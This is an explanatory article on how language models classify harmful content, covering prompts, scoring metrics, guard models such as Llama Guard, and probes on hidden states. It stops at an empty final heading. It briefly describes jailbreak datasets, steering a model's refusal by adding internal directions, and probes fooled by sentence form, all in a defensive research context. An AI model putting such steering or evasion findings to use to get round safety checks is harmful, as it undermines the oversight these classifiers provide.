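# Drawing Out a Language Model's Safety Knowledge by Prompting and Light Fine-Tuning to Classify Harmful Content

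## What is being drawn out when a language model classifies harmful content?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. People mostly use these models to write and to answer questions, but the models can also classify a post, a request or a whole conversation with a label such as "violates the rules" or "does not". Online platforms use these labels to decide what to remove or send to a human reviewer, and AI companies use them to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 372 studies of language models and harmful content. Two techniques dominated: writing better prompts (the text a developer or user gives the model) and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples).

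Much of this work assumes that the model has already learned a good deal about harm. A model trained on the public internet has processed threats, slurs and scams, along with many arguments about what counts as one. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Yet the model may use very little of what it learned when someone asks whether a borderline post is harassment. *Latent safety knowledge* is what a model has learned about harmful content but does not reliably use in its answers. *Elicitation* means getting the model to use that knowledge, through a prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. *Teaching* means giving the model new knowledge through training.

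Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that at Meta, going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold. If a model already has the knowledge needed to apply a new rule, a platform may get by with a careful prompt or the first few hundred examples; otherwise, it has to pay for the larger set.

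### What each stage of training contributes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model text from across the internet, often after filtering out some of the harmful material, and adjust its internal weights until it predicts that text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model continues text, which makes it awkward to use as a classifier. For example, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pretrained model Llama2-7b produced only malformed output when asked to label conversations as "safe" or "unsafe", so its score was recorded as zero. That score reflects the model's failure to answer in the required form, not what it had learned about harm.

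Instruction tuning deals with the format problem. Developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. An *aligned model* is one that has had both instruction tuning and safety training.

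The effect on behaviour is large. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at its released training stages, using another model to judge its answers to harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%, and after the later stages the final instruction-following version had a rate of 3.9%. However, these figures measure how the model responds to harmful requests, and a model could learn to refuse more readily using distinctions it had picked up in pretraining. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, safety fine-tuning does leave traces in a model's internal activations, but those traces may not amount to new knowledge.

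### From a prompt to a score

Liu and colleagues write a classification prompt as an instruction, a policy and the content, joined end to end. The *policy* is the written rule that defines which content counts as a violation. It need not concern anything serious. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask the model to answer 1 or 0, and compare the probabilities of those two tokens:

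score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

Dividing by the sum discards any probability the model put on other tokens, such as "Yes" or "I". A model computes its probabilities by exponentiating raw outputs called logits and scaling the results to add up to one. The scaling cancels in the division, so the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(z₀ − z₁)), where z₁ and z₀ are the logits of the two tokens, and its value depends only on the difference between them.

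Suppose, to take an invented case, that someone writes to a delivery company: "Lose my parcel once more and I'm coming down to the depot to sort you lot out." It might be a threat, or a customer blowing off steam. A developer tries three prompts and gets these (equally invented) probabilities:

| Prompt | P(1) | P(0) | Score | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question: "Is this post harmful?" | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0 |
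| Strict policy: any threat to confront staff in person is a violation, however vague | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Lenient policy: only a threat that names a specific violent act is a violation | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0 |

Under the bare question, the model has to use its own threshold for harm, and the score is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.40. The strict policy doubles the score. Only part of this increase comes from elicitation, because the policy also supplied the information that vague threats count. The model itself recognised "sort you lot out" as a vague threat.

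Someone also has to choose the threshold. At 0.35, the same model would flag the post with the bare question too. Liu and colleagues set their threshold on a separate batch of labelled examples, to meet a target for either false positives or false negatives.

This way of scoring works less well when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written whether a post breaks the rule, it puts nearly all its probability on the matching label, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1 and no longer separate confident calls from doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues found this pattern and smoothed the scores by sampling several chains of reasoning for the same post and averaging the probabilities. Martin and Roger instead ask a reasoning model to state a score between 0 and 100 after it finishes reasoning.

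### Measuring how good the scores are

Here are eight more invented posts, with the labels that human reviewers gave them and a model's scores.

| Post | Reviewers' label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.80 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.65 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.45 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.40 |
| 6 | harmful | 0.35 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.20 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags posts 1, 2 and 3. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here two out of three, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here two out of four, or 0.50. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. The same calculation with "harmless" as the target class gives 0.67. *Macro-F1* is the average of the two F1 values, 0.62. Because it weights both classes equally, a classifier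 that does badly on the rarer class can't get a high macro-F1.

*AUC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random harmful post scores above a random harmless one. The harmful post scores higher in 13 of the table's 16 pairs of harmful and harmless posts, so the AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the classifier flag posts 1 to 6. Recall rises to 1.00 and F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.80, while precision stays at 0.67 and AUC does not change. Rewording a prompt may therefore increase F1 just by raising all the scores, so that more posts pass a fixed threshold, without separating harmful posts from harmless ones any better. AUC is usually the safer measure for claims about a model's knowledge.

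AUROC can still overstate how useful a classifier will be when most traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 495 harmless posts along with the 90 harmful ones, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is about 15%. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use a variant, logAUC, that counts only performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Inan and colleagues report *AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. AUPRC depends on how common harmful items are in the test set, so values from two datasets are not directly comparable.

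### Ways of using what a model knows

The easiest method is a *zero-shot* prompt, which contains no labelled examples, though it can contain a full policy. A *few-shot* prompt adds a few labelled examples. Inan and colleagues used two to four per category, mixing violations with harmless items that resemble them. The examples don't change the model's weights, so anything the model learns from them lasts only as long as the prompt does. A developer can also ask for step-by-step reasoning before the label, which lets the model work through a policy clause by clause.

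*Light fine-tuning* alters the model by training on limited data or on a small share of the weights, usually with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on harmful German social media posts, fine-tuned some models to write the label as text and others to predict it through a small classification layer on top of the last internal state. The two kinds of model made mistakes on different tweets, so the entry combined their predictions by vote. Its prompt-only baseline also used labelled data, because an automated search chose the prompt's wording by testing candidates on 10 to 20 labelled tweets per class.

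A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations instead of relying on its answers. If a probe separates harmful from harmless content but the model's answers do not, the prompt may be failing to draw out information present in the activations.

### From keyword lists to written policies

Early moderation software had no knowledge of harm. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) traces the move from keyword filters, which users could evade by slightly changing a spelling, to machine-learning classifiers such as those built on the language model BERT. Platforms trained these classifiers on posts that human annotators had labelled according to company guidelines. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier is never given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from similarities among the examples.

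The idea that a language model could judge content from a description alone emerged in 2021, when researchers showed that pretrained models recognise, to a considerable degree, the biases and toxicity in their own output. They called this ability self-diagnosis and used it in a text-generation method that takes a plain description of an unwanted behaviour and makes the model less likely to produce it.

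A year later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested the ability at larger scale in *Constitutional AI*. They gave models 438 pairs of responses and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which response was more helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 217 of the pairs for this test because models could already pick the better response in the 221 older pairs well over 90% of the time. Accuracy rose with model size. Step-by-step reasoning improved it significantly for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a little more. In a second test, models judged whether an assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations, and both reasoning and few-shot examples clearly beat a zero-shot prompt. That set included only conversations that two human raters had placed at the very top or bottom of the harm scale, so it contains none of the borderline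 cases that moderators find difficult.

Bai and colleagues then used the models' judgements as training data. A model compared pairs of responses against written principles, and the researchers used its preferences to train the next, safer assistant. Some safety training therefore already relies on a model's own classification of harm.

*Guard models*, which are language models fine-tuned to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe, followed in 2023. Inan and colleagues at Meta built Llama Guard from Llama2-7b and a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they held back for testing. Llama Guard's prompt lists six categories of harm. During training, the team sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to flag only the harms listed in its prompt.

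Since then, classifiers have come to rely more on the written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read whatever policy a developer writes and reason about it before giving a label. In March 2026 the company published ready-made policies in the form of prompts (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Models that work this way have also become small. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turned moderation into a single yes-or-no question about a supplied policy, and its model of 3 billion parameters matched or beat much larger ones with fixed categories. The model runs on one graphics card with 16GB of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

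OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This may be because the labels contain distinctions that nobody wrote into the policy, or because the model knows more than its reasoning brings out. The comparison alone is consistent with either explanation.

### Presence, access and transfer

Claims about elicitation tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the model has the knowledge, whether a prompt or light fine-tuning can bring it out, and whether the gain *transfers*, meaning that it also appears on a task or domain that was absent from the prompt design and the training data. A yes to one does not settle the others. A probe may find a clear signal that no prompt can bring out, and a prompt refined on one dataset may not improve results on another.

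One kind of transfer is to a new policy, where the content can stay the same while the rules change. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation test set, which follows a different list of categories. Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard did so well with its own categories that the two policies must largely agree, so this is a mild test of whether it follows a new policy.

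A harder test uses policies that require opposite labels for the same item, like the strict and lenient rules for the parcel post. *Steerability* is how far a model's labels change correctly when the policy changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not (2026)* measures both accuracy and the share of items whose label flips between two policies. Accuracy is needed because a model that answered at random would also flip often.

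Transfer to a new kind of harm changes what the classifier must detect. Martin and Roger, for instance, train on requests for help with cyberattacks and test on records of AI agents taking dangerous actions. Transfer to a new dataset or language keeps the harm and the rule the same but changes the text, which may come from another platform, use another community's slang, or be in German instead of English. Inan and colleagues do not guarantee Llama Guard's performance outside English, the language of all its fine-tuning data and most of its pretraining data.

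Published tests seldom vary the source of the text and the policy separately. Llama Guard's AUPRC is 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that has its own definition of toxicity. Both the text source and the policy differ, and AUPRC also tends to fall when harmful items are rarer, so we can't tell from the gap which change the model handled poorly.

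## Does the model already represent harm, and where did it learn to?

Some models can identify a request as unsafe when asked to assess it, yet comply when a user simply sends it. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, measured this gap in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their test requests came from WildJailbreak, a dataset in which about half of the instructions use wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. When the model received the requests on their own, about 50% of its responses were unsafe. When a short prompt asked it to label each request 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, it flagged 84% of the unsafe ones. If both figures cover the same requests, the model could recognise at least 34% of them as unsafe but still answered them unsafely (84 + 50 − 100).

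With the same prompt, the model passed 98% of a set of exam questions as safe, so it wasn't just flagging everything. But exam questions look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so this result is weak evidence of how it handles borderline cases. Llama Guard passed 99% of the exam questions but flagged only 56% of the unsafe requests.

Mistral-7B evidently had some information about harm that its ordinary replies did not reflect. A labelling prompt can elicit this information, but the result depends on how the question is worded. Researchers can also read the model's internal activations without asking it a question.

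### How to read a hidden state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer builds on. A token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the state of the last token can carry information about the whole text. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.
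2. Run each text through the model and save the last token's hidden state at one layer. The model doesn't need to write anything.
3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the saved numbers, leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Test the classifier on texts held back from step 3.

The usual choice for step 3 is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

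P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states. The probability depends only on how far along that direction a text's hidden state lies.

A simpler method, which needs no weights, averages the hidden states of the safe examples, does the same for the unsafe ones, and gives a new text the label of the nearer average, or *prototype*. The choice of distance matters a good deal. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first varies a lot for reasons unrelated to harm, such as topic (standard deviation 4), and the second varies little (standard deviation 0.5). The safe prototype is at (0, 0), the unsafe one is at (2, 2), and a new request is at (−1, 2). Its ordinary squared distance is 5 from the safe prototype and 9 from the unsafe one, so the method labels it safe.

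*Mahalanobis distance* divides each difference by the usual spread in that direction, and also corrects for correlations between the numbers. The squared distances become 16.06 and 0.56, and the request now counts as unsafe. In general, with Σ for the covariance matrix and μ for a prototype:

d²(h, μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If both classes share the same Σ, subtracting the squared distance to the unsafe mean from the squared distance to the safe mean leaves 2(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h plus a constant. This is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, as in logistic regression, so the prototype method is then also a linear probe. It computes its weights directly from averages and covariances.

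### What small classifiers recover

Moderating a chatbot with its own hidden states takes little extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. *Legilimens* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) described an early moderation system built this way. Chrabąszcz and colleagues first tried a small neural network on the last token's hidden state in Mistral-7B. It flagged 87% of the unsafe WildJailbreak requests and 1% of the exam questions. A larger network that read every token's hidden state flagged 95% of the unsafe requests but also 15% of the exam questions, which suggests that it overfit the training data.

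In the same experiments, putting the labelling prompt in front of each request barely helped the small network (88% instead of 87%), so the hidden state already held most of the information the prompt could bring out. When the researchers trained a separate linear probe at every layer, accuracy was high from about the fifteenth layer on, roughly halfway through the model.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Chrabąszcz and colleagues replaced the neural network with prototypes. They measured each input's Mahalanobis distance to the safe and unsafe averages at every layer, then combined the distances using a regression that penalized the number of layers used. The table gives the average F1 across their harmful-content datasets, as a percentage. For three of the four models, changing the distance measure improved F1 much more than adding layers did.

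| Model | Ordinary distance, last layer | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.6 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

With the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters), the method reached an F1 of about 85, higher than several much larger guard models. It was competitive with as few as 1,000 labelled examples, and it flagged only about 1% of benign prompts. The researchers also tried reasoning models, reading the hidden state either at the end of the prompt or after the model had finished reasoning. For models above 1.7 billion parameters, reading it after the reasoning improved F1 by at most half a point, and for smaller models, reading it at the end of the prompt worked better. This suggests that, for this kind of label, most of the useful information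 was present before the model began reasoning.

In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) made the classifier even smaller. Their method, Layer Enhanced Classification, cuts a model off at an intermediate layer and fits a linear classifier to the hidden state there, with a penalty on large weights. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, the classifier has 897, one for each of the 896 numbers in the hidden state plus a constant. The researchers trained a classifier at every layer on samples of 5 to 3,000 examples, then tested them all on the same 1,700 items.

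At layer 12 of 24, the Qwen classifier reached a weighted F1 (the average of each class's F1, weighted by class size) of 0.82 after five examples, 0.87 after fifteen, and 0.95 with more data. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest general models, scored 0.82 on the same items, while two versions of the guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 and 0.71. A classifier on the hidden states of the smaller Llama Guard reached 0.96, so guard models may also have information that their answers don't reflect.

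The half-billion-parameter model may not have already known what harmful content is, even though fifteen examples seem far too few to teach it. All the unsafe items came from one dataset, SALAD, and all the safe ones were ordinary chats from another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a classifier could get a high score just by learning to tell the two datasets apart.

Sawtell and colleagues also trained the classifier to sort items into 66 categories, one safe and 65 unsafe, and it reached a weighted F1 of 0.72. About half the items are safe, so those can contribute at most about 0.50 to the score. At least about 0.22 must come from the unsafe half, which implies an average F1 of at least about 0.44 across the 65 kinds of harm. A classifier that could only tell SALAD from LMSYS would not score that high. The hidden states must contain a good deal of information about the subject of each harmful request.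 However, SALAD pools several sources, so the classifier may partly be telling those apart, and the hidden states could represent a request's subject without representing that it is harmful.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful or because something in the wording set off a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. In chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the researchers compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the state at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins.

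The researchers averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the request and at the end of the template, separately for harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it accepted. They then compared these averages with the hidden states for harmful requests the model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones it had wrongly refused. At the end of the request, most of these hidden states were closer to the average that matched the request's harmfulness, but at the end of the template they were closer to the average that matched the model's decision. A model may therefore refuse a question about how to kill the lights in a room even though its hidden state at the end of the question resembles those of harmless requests.

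To test whether the model uses the harmfulness and refusal signals differently, rather than just storing them at different positions, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each. The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them, so it's still unclear whether the two have the same function.

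The researchers therefore set up a task where the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer was therefore an agreeable word for harmful requests and a word that sounds like a refusal for harmless ones. On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answers from "No" to "Certainly", as if the requests were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests moved the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models gave similar results.

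A later attempt to repeat this kind of steering only partly succeeded. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies by adding a harm direction. The same method at first flipped 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, but it flipped none in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. The separation between harm and refusal also appeared in a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, where the cosine between the harm direction and the later refusal direction was 0.16. The evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that one direction controls the judgement of harm in every model.

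Zhao and colleagues then turned the harmfulness signal into a classifier called Latent Guard. At each layer, it takes the hidden state at the end of the request and computes its cosine similarity to the average for harmful requests, minus its similarity to the average for harmless ones. It flags the request if the mean of this difference over all layers is positive. The averages came from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table shows how often Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 gave the right label to requests that each chat model had handled wrongly.

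| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

Latent Guard is good at recognizing harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, but much worse at catching harmful requests that the model accepted. On Llama 3 and Qwen2 it caught only slightly more than half of these, and on Qwen2 it did worse than Llama Guard. When those two models accept a harmful request, the internal signal of harm is often missing.

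A refusal is therefore a poor substitute for a harm label when building a classifier, and the choice of which token to probe matters. Chrabąszcz and colleagues read Mistral's hidden state at the last token of the template, which is where the refusal signal dominates in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied. A probe trained there on ordinary data may learn the model's decision to refuse, because harmful requests and refused requests are usually the same ones. Such a probe would look accurate but would repeat the model's mistakes in the cases where an independent check would be most useful.

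In the "Certainly" or "No" task, the refusal direction affected which word the model chose without changing its underlying judgement. If a prompt uses "No" as the label for harmless content, a tendency to refuse could therefore push the model towards calling a harmful post harmless. Neutral labels such as 1 and 0 might reduce this risk, though Zhao and colleagues did not test them.

They also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, while the refusal direction stays much the same. So hidden states at the end of the request should be more useful both for detecting harm and for identifying its type.

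### Do probes detect harm or the style of a dataset?

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are all questions and the harmless ones are all commands, it can reach 100% accuracy by detecting questions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the published success of probes comes from such shortcuts.

They first tested the probes on new datasets. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out items from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught between 0% and 43.4%. Even on Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions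 caught only about 0.5% of each. Most results were far worse than chance, so the probes had learned something that led them to classify harmful requests as harmless. That was probably sentence form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench is full of commands, as is the harmless Alpaca set.

Next, the researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words and uses no language model. Its accuracy on held-out items from the same datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score well on this kind of test without understanding harm.

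Their most direct test neutralised the content of harmful prompts and kept the form. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts with innocent ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass the new prompts as harmless. The probes passed only 8% to 37% of them and flagged the rest. Then GPT-4o reworded the neutralised prompts so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful originals, and most of the errors disappeared. These are the results on AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

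| Model | Accuracy on original items | Neutralised prompts passed as harmless | Neutralised and reworded prompts passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes were also sensitive to single words. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem.

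Wang and colleagues then asked three of the same models directly whether prompts were safe. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of items in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to pick it up. That seems right for these datasets, but the researchers did not report results for the same question on the neutralised prompts, which would have been the fairest comparison. Contrary to the usual picture of probes, asking directly brought out knowledge that the probes missed, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

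The Layer Enhanced Classification scores for separating safe from unsafe content are highly vulnerable to this critique, because the two classes came from different datasets. The 66-category result is less so. The prototype method has better support. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on one of three datasets at a time and tested it on the datasets it had not seen. It generalised better than the other methods based on hidden states, several of which lost a lot of accuracy.

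Latent Guard and the probes of Wang and colleagues gave different results on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Latent Guard correctly classified as harmless 78.5% to 100% of those that the chat models had refused. The two methods used different tokens, layers and training data, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in results. But the contrast is evidence that hidden states hold more than vocabulary and sentence form, as are the steering experiments, at least for the models where they worked.

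The critique has some weak points. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUC, so some of the collapse may only reflect a downward shift in all the scores on the new datasets. They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found harmful prompts clustering with their neutralised versions. Such a plot shows only the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it may miss harm if harm accounts for little of the variation, like the second number in the example above. The gains from Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions with little variation, fit this explanation.

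Hidden states appear to carry information about harm, but a probe's high score on held-out items from its training datasets is poor evidence of this. A developer can test a probe with little effort by rewriting a few hundred of the harmful test items to be harmless and checking whether the probe still flags them.

### What comes from pretraining

If a probe finds a real representation of harm in a base model, the model must have learned it in pretraining.

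Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, compared base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted simple classifiers to the last token's hidden state at every layer. Accuracy was close to guessing before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more layers. It was about the same for base and chat models. The researchers concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, and that safety training then connects those concepts to refusals.

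The data has the flaw that the critique of probes identifies. The harmful prompts came from public benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise who wrote a prompt. Zhou and colleagues treat the near-chance accuracy before the first layer as a sign that the classifiers were not overfitting, but at that stage the last token's state contains only that token, so the classifiers could not have detected sentence style either. Wang and colleagues found that probes on base models also did very well on familiar datasets and very badly on a new one.

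*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing on text from a different source. The study examined seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models using moral foundations theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers computed a direction from about 200 short invented scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. A direction that captured only the style of the scenarios would be unlikely to work on those posts.

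All 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation showed some separation, though it was weak in places. Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.55 (0.5 is guessing) for every combination, measured at the layer that worked best. The effect of later training on the representations depended on the model family. It strengthened care in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers take this as evidence that later training rearranges a moral structure that pretraining has already built.

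Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when it learns to represent harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their prototype method to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Average F1 rose from 54% after 1 billion tokens of pretraining to 72% after 40 billion, which is less than 1% of the 5 trillion tokens the model eventually saw. The rest of pretraining added 6 points, and supervised fine-tuning added about 10. By this measure, pretraining accounts for about 24 of the 34 points gained after the first checkpoint.

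Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo 3 7B through 25 stages of training and computed directions that separate moral from neutral text in three datasets. Together, these directions span a three-dimensional moral subspace. At step 1,000, early in pretraining, this subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to the one in the finished base model, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757. Reinforcement learning and the other later stages hardly moved it. Latif and colleagues saw the same model's unsafe answers drop sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

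Later training, by contrast, seems to have built most of the refusal direction from scratch. The direction in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, about twice what Reblitz-Richardson would expect by chance. The stable geometry of the moral subspace does not establish that the early model could make difficult moral distinctions. A probe for moral content scored 100% at every stage, even when the model was barely trained, so it may be detecting vocabulary.

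Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) report contrary evidence in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*. They used 256 pairs of nearly identical prompts, with one harmful and one harmless prompt in each pair. When they plotted the hidden states, the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in two unaligned models but separated in the aligned versions of those models.

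Pretraining may teach the broad distinctions and later training sharpen the fine ones, which would reconcile these findings. A base model may separate requests about weapons from requests about cooking, yet do poorly when a single word determines whether a request is harmful. The prototype results fit this explanation, since Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that base models did well on data similar to the training examples but lost more accuracy on new datasets than instruction-tuned models did. But on Wang and colleagues' new dataset, the probe on the base model did slightly better than the one on the instruction-tuned version for two of three models, although their probes generalised so badly that the comparison may not mean much.

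There is therefore a fairly strong case that models learn broad moral and safety-related concepts during pretraining, but a weaker case that they also learn the fine distinctions, which moderators need most.

### From a moral concept to a content policy

A clear concept of morality would not be enough for a model to identify which posts to remove, partly because the model represents harm largely separately from morality. Reblitz-Richardson found that only 18% of the harm direction in gpt-oss-20b, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, lay within the moral subspace, which separates moral stories from neutral ones. The figure was 11% in a group of smaller reasoning models.

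A model can also represent a concept that has little effect on a particular decision. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping the moral part reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. So even when two models both represent morality, one model's refusals may depend on it much more than the other's.

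The larger problem is that a policy contains decisions nobody could derive from a general idea of harm. Many people think cheating on a partner is wrong, but few platforms would remove a post confessing to it. Posting the same advert in ten forums is at most a minor wrong, yet most forums prohibit it. A policy may allow a slur when a news report quotes it and forbid it when a user directs it at someone, or treat a question about lethal doses differently on a forum for nurses. It also has to define how specific a threat must be to violate it.

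The strict policy forbids the angry customer's message about the parcel depot, and the lenient one allows it. A probe that reads only the message gives it the same score under both. Its scores reflect the policy of whoever labelled its training data, including the exceptions and any inconsistencies. Adding the policy to the text might help, because the hidden state of the last token could then reflect both the policy and the message. The labelling prompt that Chrabąszcz and colleagues put in front of their requests made almost no difference, but it gave only a general definition of unsafe content and did not set a new boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

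If the platform changes its rule on vague threats, it will have to relabel examples and refit the probe, or at least move the threshold. With a prompt, it can rewrite one sentence of the policy, but it then has to check that the model's labels change.

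## How can eliciting knowledge be told apart from teaching it?

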